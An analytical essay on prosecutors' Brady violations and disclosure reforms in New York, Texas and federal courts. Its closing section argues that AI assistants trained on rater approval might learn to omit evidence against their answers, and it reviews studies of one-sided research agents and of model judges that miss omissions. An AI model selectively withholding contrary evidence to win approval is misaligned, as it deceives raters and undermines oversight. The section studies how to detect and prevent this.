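A recent New York case shows that prosecutors can go undisciplined even after a judge has said they deliberately hid evidence. George Bell, Rohan Bolt and Gary Johnson each spent 24 years in prison for the 1996 murders of a check-cashing shop's owner and the off-duty police officer guarding him. Judge Joseph Zayas threw out their convictions in March 2021. *A judge said Queens prosecutors hid evidence* (Kost, 2026) describes what the defence had not received.

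Police reports linked the killings to a robbery crew called Speedstick. Two years before Bell's trial, Charles Testagrossa, one of the lead prosecutors, wrote notes identifying a crew member as the likely getaway driver. When Bell's lawyers asked at trial about a Speedstick connection, Testagrossa told the court there was none. His colleague Brad Leventhal called their requests a "fishing expedition". The defence also did not know that the witness who first accused the three men had a history of hearing voices. The district attorney's office reinvestigated the case and agreed that prosecutors had withheld exculpatory evidence.

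A lawyer for Bell complained to the state's attorney grievance committee, which investigates lawyers in private. On 14 July 2026 the committee closed the complaints against seven prosecutors in a five-sentence letter. It cited "insufficient evidence" that they had broken the rules for lawyers but did not explain this finding.

The committee may have had reasons for its decision. Leventhal's lawyer, a friend and former colleague, described several rounds of questions and hundreds of pages of exhibits. The committee also had to judge what each prosecutor had done and known, while Zayas could throw out the convictions without deciding what each had done and known. But Zayas did find that the concealment was deliberate, and nobody outside the process can tell why the committee reached a different conclusion. Kost reported that an appeals court ruling in the summer of 2026 could open New York's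 grievance system to the public.

Testagrossa and Leventhal both resigned as prosecutors soon after Zayas's ruling, and Leventhal also gave up a law school teaching post. Their lawyers say the damage to their careers is irreparable. A public ruling can therefore harm a prosecutor's career even without formal discipline, though most rulings attract far less attention than this one. The three exonerated men have received more than $60 million from the city and state.

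### New York's commission on prosecutors

New York also has a Commission on Prosecutorial Conduct, the only body in the state that deals solely with prosecutors. Legislators created it in 2018, but the state's district attorneys sued, and a judge ruled it unconstitutional in 2020. Legislators revised the law in 2021, and the commission then went without staff for years, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *Queens DA sues to shut down state prosecutorial watchdog* (2026). The commission began work in 2024.

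By late November 2026 it had made one public finding, censuring Sandra Doorley, a former district attorney, for using her position to try to get out of a speeding ticket. The finding did not concern evidence.

The commission has recently become more active. In the summer of 2026 it sent the Queens district attorney, Melinda Katz, three subpoenas for records connected with the case of Bell, Bolt and Johnson. Katz sued on 6 November, arguing that the state constitution leaves discipline of lawyers to an appeals court and that the commission has no power over prosecutors who have left office. In mid-November the commission took the Suffolk County district attorney to court for refusing to comply with its subpoenas, and the Orange County district attorney then sued the commission over the subpoenas it had sent him, according to Rayman (2026), in *Queens DA Katz seeks to block prosecutor watchdog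 investigating wrongful convictions*. None of these lawsuits has been decided.

Katz's constitutional argument has some weight, since a similar one succeeded in 2020. Her argument about former prosecutors would do more to weaken the commission's ability to handle *Brady* violations. Violations take so long to surface that the responsible prosecutor has often left office, and one still in office could end an investigation by resigning.

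A lawyer for the commission said the disputes in Suffolk and Orange counties appeared to be a coordinated effort by prosecutors to undermine it. The district attorneys' association, led by the Suffolk district attorney, replied that the grievance committees can already suspend or disbar prosecutors. In the Queens case, a committee took five years to decide not to do either.

### Internal review at the Justice Department

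Federal prosecutors answer first to the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility. If the office concludes that a career lawyer violated a clear standard intentionally or recklessly, it refers the case to a separate unit, which decides whether to discipline the lawyer and whether to inform the state bar. An honest oversight does not count as misconduct, which is reasonable, but this threshold gives prosecutors a reason to describe a failure to disclose as an oversight.

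The office opens few full investigations. Goudsward and Heath (2026) found in *At Trump's DOJ, watchdogs gutted as misconduct complaints soar* that it received 1,666 complaints in fiscal 2025 and opened seven full investigations, the fewest in two decades. It had averaged more than 18 a year over the previous decade. The office had shrunk from 29 employees to 16 since President Trump returned to office in 2025, and his administration had fired its director without naming a replacement.

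Misconduct complaints rose 54% in two years, to 2,081 in fiscal 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Misconduct Complaints Rose About 54% in Two Years* (2026), which summarises a report by the Justice Department's inspector general. The office opened 10 full investigations that year, or one for every 208 complaints, and 33 less formal inquiries.

Most complaints lack evidence or fall outside the office's remit, so the other 207 should not be treated as ignored violations. The totals also include all kinds of alleged misconduct by the department's lawyers and do not show how many complaints concerned withheld evidence. The Department of Justice's *Investigative Summaries* list at least one investigation of late Brady disclosure, from 2020. The drop in investigations while complaints were rising is more worrying than the low ratio, since the ratio has always been low.

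Even when the department finds misconduct, punishment does not always follow, as the voided suspensions in the Stevens case showed.

### The proposal to review complaints before state bars do

In March 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) proposed a rule that would give it the right to review state bar complaints against its current and former lawyers before the bar does. The department would ask the bar to suspend any investigation during the review and would tell its employees not to give the bar any non-public information. If a bar refused to wait, the department would take unspecified "appropriate action."

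The department says that political activists now use bar complaints to attack its officials, and that this could discourage its lawyers from representing the government vigorously. It also argues that its own investigators know the work better than a state bar and can see privileged documents that a bar cannot. It says that most state bars already wait for the internal investigation to finish, and that most take no further action after the department refers a lawyer to them.

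Fourteen Republican state attorneys general support the proposal. America First Legal, a conservative group, wants the department to take over ethics complaints against its lawyers entirely. Opponents include the American Bar Association, the justices of Georgia's highest court and other state attorneys general, mostly Democrats, Diaz reported. Their main legal objection rests on a 1998 statute, the McDade-Murtha Amendment, which subjects federal prosecutors to state ethics rules "to the same extent and in the same manner" as other lawyers in the state. The department reads the statute as covering the content of the rules but not who enforces them.

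That reading is strained, because it is hard to describe two lawyers as being treated in the same manner when a state would investigate a private lawyer as soon as it received a complaint but would have to wait for the Attorney General before investigating a prosecutor. The department's point about politically motivated complaints is more serious, because the officials it names are prominent and their cases mostly concern political disputes. But the rule would also apply to an ordinary prosecutor accused of hiding a witness's statement.

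The effect on such a case would depend on how long the review took. The department's explanation of the rule includes no time limit, and the office that would do the review had 18 positions in fiscal 2026. It is also unclear what a state bar could do if the department cleared the lawyer. The department says bars would keep their power to investigate, but it expressly gives them the option to go ahead only when it has found a violation.

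The department says state bars rarely act on its referrals. If that is right, federal prosecutors already face little outside discipline. The proposal would then take away less than its critics fear, but the rarity of outside discipline is a poor reason to delay it.

The proposal was not yet final in early December 2026. On 13 May, the department sued the body that disciplines lawyers in Washington, D.C., over its efforts to penalise federal officials (De Haan, 2026, *DOJ Sues DC Bar for Disciplining Officials, Cites Ed Martin Charges*). Attorneys general in 20 states oppose the department's attempt to halt one of those cases, against the former official Jeffrey Clark, according to Law360's *AGs Say DOJ Suit Would 'Upend' Atty Discipline System*. These disciplinary cases do not concern withheld evidence, but Washington's disciplinary authorities also brought the 2015 case over a shooting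 victim's undisclosed statement. The city's highest court did not sanction that prosecutor because the rule had been unclear.

### Whether the case for immunity holds up

Powell was right that many defendants would sue if they could. Courts rejected all but 22 of the 620 Brady claims that Ridolfi and colleagues studied. A prosecutor who had to defend against even a fraction of such claims in person would have little time for other work. Prosecutors also need to be able to drop a case against an unpopular defendant, or charge a powerful one, without worrying about their savings.

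But since *Imbler* the Supreme Court has created another protection against unfounded suits. Under *Heck v. Humphrey* (1994), a convicted person generally cannot sue for damages over a wrongful conviction until a court or governor has set it aside. This rule would stop nearly all the failed claims in Ridolfi's sample. McAward's figures suggest that about 21 people a year could meet the condition because of a Brady violation. Some of them would have no case against the prosecutor, because the police had hidden the evidence or the failure to disclose it was accidental.

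Powell expected criminal charges and professional discipline to restrain prosecutors who could not be sued, but both are so rare that they probably deter few people. The threat of public disgrace may be a stronger deterrent.

The case for White's exception for withheld evidence therefore looks stronger now than it did in 1976. But prosecutors who made honest mistakes could still be sued under it, since a plaintiff can allege that any missing document was hidden on purpose, and they might face months of questioning before a judge dismissed the claim. The exception might also deter less than its supporters hope. Schwartz (2014) found in *Police Indemnification* that police officers personally paid 0.02% of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against them, because their employers nearly always paid the rest. Governments would probably pay for prosecutors too.

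A simpler rule would make the office liable for its staff's Brady violations without proof of a policy or a pattern. Thompson would have kept his $14 million, and no individual prosecutor would have had to risk his savings. An office that paid for its violations would also have a reason to train its staff and keep better files. However, the money would have to come from the office's own budget to have much effect, and an office that lost $14 million might have to lay off prosecutors it needs to review its files.

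## What happened where disclosure rules were changed

A prosecutor can be disciplined, or a prosecutor's office sued, only after someone has found the missing evidence. Several legislatures have tried to get more evidence to the defence before trial. Each law took effect on a known date, so researchers can compare cases from before and after it, though other things were changing at the same time.

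| Law | What prosecutors must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 2004 | Open the complete police and prosecution files in felony cases | A judge, if the defence complains |
| Texas, 2013 | Disclose police reports and witness statements on request, and favourable information without one | Both sides, who must acknowledge a list of what the defence received |
| New York, 2020 | Hand over 21 kinds of material by a deadline, without a request | The prosecutor certifies compliance, and the defence can challenge the certificate |
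| Federal courts, 2020 | Obey *Brady*, under an order that the judge must issue | The judge, if a breach comes to light |

### Open files in North Carolina and Texas

Before 2004, North Carolina's discovery system closely matched the federal rules, according to NACDL. The legislature then gave felony defendants a right to the complete files of the police and the prosecutor. Klinkosum's *Pursuing Discovery in Criminal Cases* lists two exceptions, privileged material and work product, which roughly means the lawyers' own notes and strategy. The police must give the prosecutor their whole file. A prosecutor who follows the law doesn't have to judge whether an item is favourable or predict its effect on a jury, so her confidence in the defendant's guilt has less effect on what she discloses.

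In 2011 the legislature made it a felony for prosecutors or police officers to wilfully leave out or misrepresent material that belongs in the file. It also told courts considering personal sanctions against a prosecutor to presume good faith if the prosecutor had made a reasonably diligent inquiry. Another prosecutor still has to bring the felony charge and prove that the conduct was wilful.

The open-file law was already in force during the Duke lacrosse case. Nifong still handed over a selective report, but the law gave the players' lawyers a basis for demanding the laboratory's complete files. The case increased interest in open files elsewhere. But Fox (2013) argued that an open file is useless in the worst cases, because a prosecutor willing to hide evidence can keep it out of the file. He also feared that prosecutors would overwhelm defence lawyers with documents, on purpose or by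 accident.

As Fox argues, an open-file law depends on the honesty of the people who fill the file. But McAward classified about a third of prosecutors' violations as something other than bad faith, and an open file should catch some of those, such as when a prosecutor reads a statement but doesn't disclose it because they miss its value to the defense.

Texas used to leave much of discovery to the judge, who could order it if the defendant showed good cause. The advocacy group Texas Appleseed reported in 2013 that most district attorneys had more generous policies of their own. A defendant's access to evidence therefore depended partly on the county. The Michael Morton Act replaced the good-cause standard later that year. In the training slides *In the Wake of Michael Morton*, Reamey (2017) calls the result a mandatory open-file policy.

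The Act requires prosecutors to produce police reports, witness statements and other evidence if the defence asks. They must also disclose any exculpatory, impeachment or mitigating information, even without a request. An officer's notes are covered even if he never testifies, so a prosecutor could no longer withhold them, as Ken Anderson did, by keeping the investigator off the witness stand. Before a plea or a trial, both sides must acknowledge a list of what the defence has received.

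The first part uses the word "material", which prosecutors could have taken to mean what it means in *Bagley*. In *Watkins v. State* (2021), Texas's highest criminal court held that it means having a logical connection to a fact that matters in the case. This is close to the ordinary meaning that Marshall thought the word was meant to have in *Brady*.

The list makes later disputes easier to settle because nobody has to remember what the prosecutor handed over years earlier. But it doesn't show what the prosecutor withheld. If the Act had been in force when George Alvarez pleaded guilty, a list that omitted the jail videos would have looked complete to his lawyer.

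### What changed for defendants

In 2017, Ben Grunwald compared outcomes in North Carolina and Texas before and after the two open-file laws. He found little sign that defendants fared better on average, although supporters of open files had expected them to get fairer results. Braun et al. (2025) recount one possible explanation, that defence lawyers do not take full advantage of the evidence, perhaps because they lack the time.

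Digital records support this explanation. Some Texas counties now share evidence through online platforms that log whether a lawyer has opened the files. *Neglected Discovery*, a study of felony cases from 2018 to 2020, found that defence lawyers never opened any of the available electronic evidence in a substantial number of cases. The rate varied with factors including the county, the lawyer's experience, and the type of offence and file. The study covered four counties, according to *Data Show that Many Defense Attorneys Skip Reviewing Discovery Evidence* (2026), so the rates may not hold for the rest of Texas.

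A log of opened files is an imperfect measure of a defense lawyer's diligence. A lawyer may open a file without reading it. Another may leave it unopened because they have seen a paper copy or because their client wants to plead guilty at once. Still, a lawyer who never opens the files cannot find a witness's earlier statement in them.

Grunwald's result could also have explanations other than lazy or overworked lawyers. Many Texas offices already shared more than the old law required, so the Act may have changed little there. Average outcomes are also a poor measure of help that reaches very few people. If the Act saved one defendant in 200 from conviction, the conviction rate would fall by half a percentage point, which ordinary year-to-year changes could easily hide. Finally, most files contain strong evidence of guilt, and seeing it may persuade defendants to plead guilty.

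Grunwald's findings therefore count against the claim that open files change the typical case. They are weak evidence about the rare case in which the file contains something like the Stoltzfus papers. Turner and Redlich's survey of lawyers strongly suggests that North Carolina's prosecutors share more of their files than Virginia's did, so access changed even if most sentences stayed the same.

### New York's certificates and its clock

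New York went further by adding a deadline and a penalty. Under its old law, which critics called the "blindfold" law, defence lawyers had to ask for evidence in writing, and prosecutors could hold back witnesses' statements until the trial began. Article 245 of the state's criminal procedure law replaced it in January 2020. *Discovery Reform in New York* (Rodriguez, 2025) explains how the new law works.

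Prosecutors must hand over 21 listed kinds of material, including electronic recordings, the names of officers with relevant information, and statements by anyone who knows something relevant, even if that person will not testify. They have 20 days after arraignment if the defendant is in jail and 35 if not. They can take another 30 days if the material is voluminous or they cannot reasonably obtain it in time. The law treats anything the police hold as in the prosecutor's possession.

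The list of what must be disclosed includes favourable information, whether or not it is material. The duty applies even if nobody has written the information down or the prosecutor does not believe it. Leaving an awkward interview unreported, as the agent Mary Beth Kepner did in the Stevens case, would not avoid the duty, but the defence would still need some way to learn that the interview had taken place.

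Prosecutors who offer a plea bargain must disclose the evidence at least seven days before the offer expires, or at least three days before if the defendant is charged with a felony but has not yet been indicted. A defendant can waive this right, but prosecutors ordinarily cannot make the waiver a condition of the offer. Federal prosecutors set such a condition in their offer to Angela Ruiz.

After a conviction in New York, a defendant who never received a prosecution witness's statement must show a reasonable possibility that the nondisclosure materially contributed to the result. The state thus applies a materiality test to the remedy but not to the duty to disclose. Justice Marshall wanted a similar separation, but he would have put the burden of proof on the prosecution.

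The penalty comes from the state's speedy-trial law. Prosecutors must be ready for trial within six months for a felony and 90 days for the most serious class of misdemeanours. Since 2020, they have had to file a certificate of compliance to declare themselves ready, stating that they made reasonable inquiries and disclosed everything they know of that the law covers. If a judge later finds the certificate invalid, the declaration did not stop the clock, and the judge must dismiss the case if the time has run out.

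A prosecutor can therefore lose a case over evidence that would not have changed the verdict. The penalty is much larger than *Brady* provides for a minor item, and it comes early enough to affect the prosecutor who made the omission. The defence still has to notice that something is missing. It can spot a missing body camera recording if a police report mentions the camera, but it may find no sign in the file of a witness whom a detective chose to leave out.

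The speedy-trial limits also do not apply to murder and some other homicide charges. Homicide cases accounted for about half of the violations McAward collected, so New York's strongest penalty is unavailable in many of the cases where courts have found the worst failures. Judges can still exclude evidence, tell jurors to draw an adverse inference or, as a last resort, dismiss the charges.

### Deadlines and dismissals from 2019 to 2024

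The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Discovery Reform in New York* (2025) is the first study of how often prosecutors meet the new deadlines. It compares New York City, its four suburban counties and the 53 counties upstate. Its researchers corrected it in September 2025. *While Gone from the Headlines, New York Still Needs to Address Discovery* (Rempel, Hill and colleagues, 2026) gives the main figures on dismissals.

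| Share of cases dismissed under the speedy-trial law | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanours, New York City | 9% | 48% |
| Misdemeanours, suburban counties | 1% | 5% |
| Misdemeanours, upstate | 2% | 4% |
| Indicted felonies, all regions | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The small increase upstate disappears if one leaves out Monroe and Broome counties. Gothamist's *4 charts that explain how discovery reform has affected New York’s criminal cases* (2025) reported that the share for felonies of all kinds in New York City rose from 2% to 23%. The rise must have come from cases that never reached an indictment, probably including some that prosecutors reduced to misdemeanours.

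Prosecutors in the city missed most of their deadlines. In 2024 they met even the extended deadlines in under 17% of felony indictments. Suburban prosecutors met them in no more than a quarter of felony indictments and no more than half of misdemeanours. Upstate offices varied widely but did better on average.

The time limits help explain why late disclosure ended so many misdemeanour cases and so few indicted felonies. A prosecutor who misses the final 65-day disclosure deadline has 25 more days before the 90-day limit in a serious misdemeanour, and almost four months before the limit in a felony. Some periods do not count towards these limits, so the real margin is often longer, but an office that is routinely two months late would still lose far more misdemeanours than felonies.

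Part of the increase in dismissals also reflects a change in how the law treated slow disclosure. In 2019 a prosecutor could declare herself ready for trial while the defence was still waiting for the evidence, so slow disclosure did not show up in the dismissal figures as it did after 2020. The increase therefore does not show that prosecutors became slower, and prosecutors may even have been handing over evidence sooner than before.

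The evidence on case length is less settled. *The Cost of Strict Discovery* reports that practitioners generally expected fuller disclosure to shorten cases. The only significant correction in September 2025 concerned how long indicted felony cases took in New York City, so earlier accounts of that finding are unreliable. Two months before the correction, Rodriguez wrote that it was still unclear whether the reform could shorten cases.

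### The prosecutors' complaint and the defenders' reply

Prosecutors said the law made them lose cases over trivial omissions. The *Discovery Fact Sheet* (2024), which puts their case, reported that 62% of criminal cases in New York City were dismissed in 2023, up from 42% in 2019. In *Destroyed by Discovery*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Meyers (2023) called the burden of compliance untenable. According to Newsday (2025), Michael McMahon, the Staten Island district attorney, argued that defendants who want a dismissal should have to show that the disclosure failure harmed their defence. Prosecutors also accused defence lawyers of staying silent about missing items until the deadline had passed.

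Defence lawyers replied that prosecutors used to withhold evidence for months, which pushed people into pleading guilty without seeing it. They also disputed the figures. The Bronx Defenders argued in *Debunking the Rhetoric on Data* (2025) that dismissal rates had not changed in the superior courts, which handle indicted felonies. The Legal Aid Society, in *State Lawmakers Hold Press Conference in Support of New Yorks Successful Modernized Discovery Statute* (2025), cited counties outside New York City, such as Monroe, where the overall dismissal rate fell from 48% in 2019 to 41% in 2024.

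Both sides used figures selectively. The prosecutors' 62% covers dismissals for every reason, including witnesses who stopped cooperating. The Bronx Defenders' figure leaves out misdemeanours, where most of the increase occurred. Monroe is an odd example for Legal Aid, because Rempel and colleagues name it as one of the two upstate counties where speedy-trial dismissals were unusually common.

Court data suggest a smaller role for the speedy-trial law than the Data Collaborative's figures do. The law accounted for 27% of all dismissals in New York City in 2024 and less than 2% elsewhere, according to a later Newsday report. That is hard to reconcile with the Data Collaborative's figures, in which the law ended nearly half of the city's misdemeanour cases, unless the court system was counting many minor cases that the researchers left out. Neither set of figures shows how many dismissals were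 over evidence that would have helped the defendant.

Michael Rempel, who directs the Data Collaborative, told Gothamist that the city had an implementation problem. He reasoned that if the law itself made dismissals unavoidable, they would have risen in most of the state's 62 counties. This is a good argument against the claim that nobody can comply, but a weaker defence of the law's design, since a deadline that suits a small county may be unrealistic for an office with tens of thousands of cases and a huge police department.

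Rempel thought the city's police took longer than smaller forces to send evidence to prosecutors. Prosecutors interviewed for a City University of New York study also complained of "chasing paper" held by the police and other agencies. The legislature had given them only eight months to prepare, with little or no extra money, and most offices needed a new electronic system. Rempel and colleagues doubt that technology is still a good excuse after six years.

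In a survey of defence lawyers published by CDANY, an association of chief defenders, 90% said they were much better able to prepare for hearings or trial, and 81% said their negotiations with prosecutors had improved. The respondents had an interest in keeping the law, so the survey is better evidence that they valued the disclosed material than that innocent clients avoided conviction.

### The 2025 amendments

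New York's legislature changed the law in May 2025, effective 7 August. Governor Kathy Hochul and prosecutors had wanted to limit disclosure to evidence "relevant" to the case, rather than everything "related" to it. Alana Sivin, a former public defender, objected that prosecutors could then withhold items they thought insignificant, even if a defence lawyer might see their value. The *Bagley* materiality standard raises the same problem, because it also relies on prosecutors to judge how much evidence would matter to the defence.

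Legislators compromised. The New York State Bar Association's *Summary of Amendments to New York Discovery in Criminal Practice* (2025) notes that they kept the "related" wording for witness statements and favourable information, apparently to leave those duties unchanged. For several other kinds of material, they limited disclosure to items connected with the charges in the case.

The larger changes concern the certificate, which a judge can invalidate only if the prosecutor failed to act in good faith and with due diligence. The judge must consider the prosecutor's efforts as a whole. The statute lists ten factors, including the volume of evidence, the complexity of the case, whether the prosecutor reported the error herself and whether the delay harmed the defence. McMahon had wanted to require defendants to prove harm, but legislators made it one of the ten factors.

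Defence lawyers must now challenge a certificate within 35 days, with extensions for good cause and an exception for problems they could not have discovered sooner. They must also affirm that they first tried to resolve the dispute with the prosecutor. These rules address the complaint that defence lawyers were running out the clock, though Newsday noted that state data do not record how often they did so.

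The new standard builds on *People v. Bay* (2023), in which a prosecutor told the defence that a 911 call did not exist and later admitted that it did. The state's highest court held that the law requires prosecutors to make reasonable efforts, though not to be perfect, and that good faith alone is not enough.

### How judges have applied the changes

Two Bronx rulings from early 2026 show how the amended law works. In March 2025 a bakery worker accused a man named Guevarez of breaking a glass door. Prosecutors declared themselves ready for trial 57 days after the case began, without disclosing the body-camera footage from officers who had gone to the bakery. When the defence asked for it, the prosecutor replied that none existed because the police had arrested Guevarez at the station, although her own case summary mentioned officers arriving at the scene.

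Some of the footage had the wrong tags in the police system, so it did not appear under the arrest number. Prosecutors said they had contacted the police seven times before filing the certificate and nine times afterwards, but they did not produce the messages. According to the defence, footage from the station showed one of Guevarez's relatives telling officers that his accuser had pulled a knife on him. Prosecutors considered that footage unrelated to the case.

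In *People v Guevarez* (2026), Judge Goodwin ruled that the missing footage was obvious and relevant and that the prosecution had not proved it had been diligent. He invalidated the certificate and dismissed the case. Goodwin thought the amendments had only fine-tuned the law and left dismissal as the remedy once the time had run out, although the governor had described them as ending dismissals for minor errors.

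*Brady* would have done little for Guevarez at this stage. If he had been convicted and found the footage years later, he would have had to show that it was material. Under Article 245, the evidence came out within months and the burden was on the prosecution. But the man who reported the damage never got a trial, even though some of the footage had surfaced. The judge could have given the defence more time if the speedy-trial law had permitted it.

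The second case, *People v McGriff*, had the opposite outcome. Jamel McGriff was charged with failing to report a change of address. Three business days before trial, prosecutors named two witnesses from government agencies whom they had forgotten to list. At 12:33 on the morning of the trial, McGriff's lawyer moved to invalidate the certificate and dismiss the case. Bowen (2026) refused because the challenge came months too late and the lawyer had not tried to resolve the problem first. He added that the mistake was minor, since the lawyer had known all along that the prosecution would need such witnesses.

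The outcomes are consistent because an unnamed official witness matters much less than footage of the people in the dispute. But the judges differed on procedure. Bowen treated the failure to confer as enough to defeat the motion, while Goodwin left open whether it could be. Both are trial judges, so an appeals court may have to settle the question.

Nobody has yet published a comparison of dismissals before and after the amendments. Rempel and colleagues still used figures from 2024 in early 2026. They argued that the state should now focus on helping police and prosecutors meet the existing deadlines, starting with a survey of which kinds of evidence take longest to collect.

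### A federal order to obey the law

In 2020, Congress passed the Due Process Protections Act, which requires federal judges to issue an order at the first hearing that both sides' lawyers attend. The order must confirm the prosecutor's duty under *Brady* and warn of the possible consequences of breaching it. The Act does not widen the duty, set a deadline or require anyone to inspect the files.

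The order could still matter if evidence surfaces, since the lack of one kept Schuelke from recommending contempt charges in the Stevens case. But a judge can satisfy the Act with something close to an order to follow the law, which Judge Sullivan had declined to write. A prosecutor accused of contempt could argue that such an order was no more specific than *Brady* itself, and that she honestly thought the evidence was immaterial. An order that lists particular items, such as agents' handwritten notes, and sets a deadline for producing them would be much easier to enforce.

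### Whether prosecutors hide less evidence now

No study has measured whether prosecutors concealed less evidence after any of these reforms. Grunwald studied outcomes for defendants, and the New York researchers studied deadlines and dismissals. Meeting a deadline doesn't show that prosecutors disclosed everything, because a certificate of compliance filed on time may omit a witness statement that the defence will never see. A late certificate may mean that a clerk was waiting for a recording.

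Counting Brady violations before and after a reform would not reliably show whether it reduced concealment, because a good disclosure law also makes violations easier to find. Suppose officials hid favourable evidence in 1,000 cases a year before a reform and the defence found out in 1% of them, or ten. If the reform cut concealment by 40%, to 600 cases, but raised the rate of discovery to 3%, the defence would find 18.

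Concealment could also move to an earlier stage. A detective who knows that the defence will read his notes can stop taking them, and the file will then look complete to the prosecutor, the defence and any later auditor. Researchers could partly test for this by comparing how many witness interviews the police recorded in similar investigations before and after a reform. They would also need an audit of closed files like the one suggested earlier, covering cases from both periods.

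Exonerations will eventually provide some evidence, but murder exonerations that involve misconduct come an average of 17 years after conviction. At that pace, exonerations of people convicted in the first year of North Carolina's open-file law would have begun to appear in numbers around 2021. The corresponding dates would be about 2031 for Texas and 2037 for New York.

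## What the record implies for AI assistants that choose a rater's evidence

Developers train AI assistants partly on ratings from people or other AI models, which makes the kinds of answer that raters approve more likely. Raters often cannot work out the truth on a hard question alone, so the developer may have the assistant search the web or a set of documents and choose quotations to show the rater with its answer. The rater sees only a selection from the evidence pool, which is everything the assistant found or could have retrieved on the question.

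A selection of genuine quotations can still mislead, as Nifong's report did by listing only some of the DNA results. If raters approve more answers when contrary evidence is missing, training will tend to favour selections that leave it out, even if nobody intended that. The assistant would then be in roughly the position of a prosecutor under *Brady*, because it would control evidence against the outcome its training rewards.

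*DeepTRACE* (2025) audited public research agents, which search and write reports with citations, and found that they gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of questions on debated topics. Some of those agents may never have found the other side. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one plausible document that directly stated a conflicting answer, and kept the task, the truthful records and the search tool the same. Given this easy answer, the agents did not consistently go on to check the underlying records.

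Few tests of AI honesty check for omissions. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks for deceptive output. All 50 tested for false statements, nine tested for omissions, and only three touched on true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. Omissions are harder to test because someone must first specify what the answer should have included.

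### Raters who see evidence and raters who also see a verdict

The most relevant experiment on human raters is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and reached a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for unaided raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, a majority vote of the raters was more accurate.

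The researchers showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. On those 280 difficult sentences, raters who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided raters when the fact-checker's verdict was right (79% against 71%). They did about as well as unaided raters when it was wrong (64% against 62%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

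By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing them the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

These results are a good reason not to show the rater the assistant's verdict. They are less informative about slanted quotations, because the researchers had trained the fact-checker to look for reputable evidence rather than to win approval, and the raters could also search the web themselves. A rater who had only the assistant's quotations would depend on them much more.

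Even raters who do their own research may not correct a wrong answer they have already seen. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 hard questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers saw an AI model's answer, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions from the same model to guide their research. This group got 73% right, and the others got 74%. Anyone who accepted every answer from the model would have scored 75%.

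In another study by the same team, half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Both studies used models from 2023, and today's much stronger models would probably make fewer obvious mistakes for raters to catch.

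### Model judges that miss what is absent

Many developers use AI models as raters because human judgment is slow and expensive. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight designs of model judge on notes of medical consultations. They took accurate notes and removed, added or altered a fact. Each judge read the consultation transcript and scored the note.

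When the researchers had added or altered something, the judges ranked the faulty note below the accurate one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, the range was only 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. The judges could compare the note with the whole transcript. Rewording the instructions, taking several votes and using software to search for better instructions did not produce a usable detector.

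Breaking the task into steps worked better. In one version, a model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then checked whether each fact was in the note. This version flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another version did all of this in a single call, with more room for the model to reason, and flagged 36.9% and 6.2% respectively. Both failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

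A checker for research answers could use the same method, but it would have to read the evidence pool to compare it with the quotations the assistant chose.

Even with complete evidence, a rater can reach an unfair verdict. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four model judges 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset that labelled the evidence for each claim as conflicting. The judges could answer "conflicting", and their instructions used worked examples to encourage that answer. They still returned a one-sided verdict on 21% to 48% of the claims. With neutral instructions, all four did so on around 60% of the claims.

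Xu had these judges list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. Two of them listed evidence against their own verdict in about two-thirds of their one-sided verdicts on these claims (18 of 27 and 23 of 33), and the other two did so in 47% and 35%. Nobody has independently confirmed that the dataset's "conflicting" labels are right, so some of the one-sided verdicts may have been reasonable.

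Voting can also hide a conflict that one judge has spotted. In 13 of the 27 one-sided verdicts Xu examined from a panel of three judges, one judge had declined to pick a side and the other two had outvoted it. Letting a single vote for "conflicting" decide the verdict cut the panel's one-sided verdicts from 18.7% to 10%, but it also cut accuracy on claims with clear evidence from 78% to 67%.

### Who decides what matters

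A developer could require an assistant to show the rater the evidence against its own answer. No published experiment seems to have imposed this requirement and measured whether raters then judged more accurately. Applying the *Brady* record to assistants therefore rests mostly on inference, although the experiments above test parts of that inference.

An invented example shows why the wording of the duty matters. Someone asks whether closing a shopping street to cars raised the shops' takings, and the assistant's draft answer is yes. The assistant has a pool of ten items of evidence. The rater starts at even odds, multiplies or divides the odds by the strength of each item she sees, and approves the answer if she thinks it is more likely right than wrong.

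| Item | Effect on the odds that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1. City report: takings rose in the first year | × 2 |
| 2. Most shopkeepers report more trade | × 1.5 |
| 3. Card payments rose after a similar closure elsewhere | × 2 |
| 4. More people walk down the street | × 2 |
| 5. Three cafés have opened | × 1.5 |
| 6. Takings rose just as much on nearby streets open to cars | ÷ 3 |
| 7. An appendix to the city report says it left out shops that went bankrupt | ÷ 2 |
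| 8. Takings fell back in the second year | ÷ 2 |
| 9. A study of another town found no effect | ÷ 2 |
| 10. Council minutes give the date of the closure | None |

The five supporting items together give odds of 18 to 1. Adding the four adverse items divides those odds by 24, leaving 0.75 to 1, or a probability of 43%, so a rater who saw the whole pool would reject the answer.

| Rule for the assistant | Adverse items shown | Rater's probability | Rater's decision |
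|---|---|---|---|
| Show any item that would change the verdict on its own | None | 95% | Approves |
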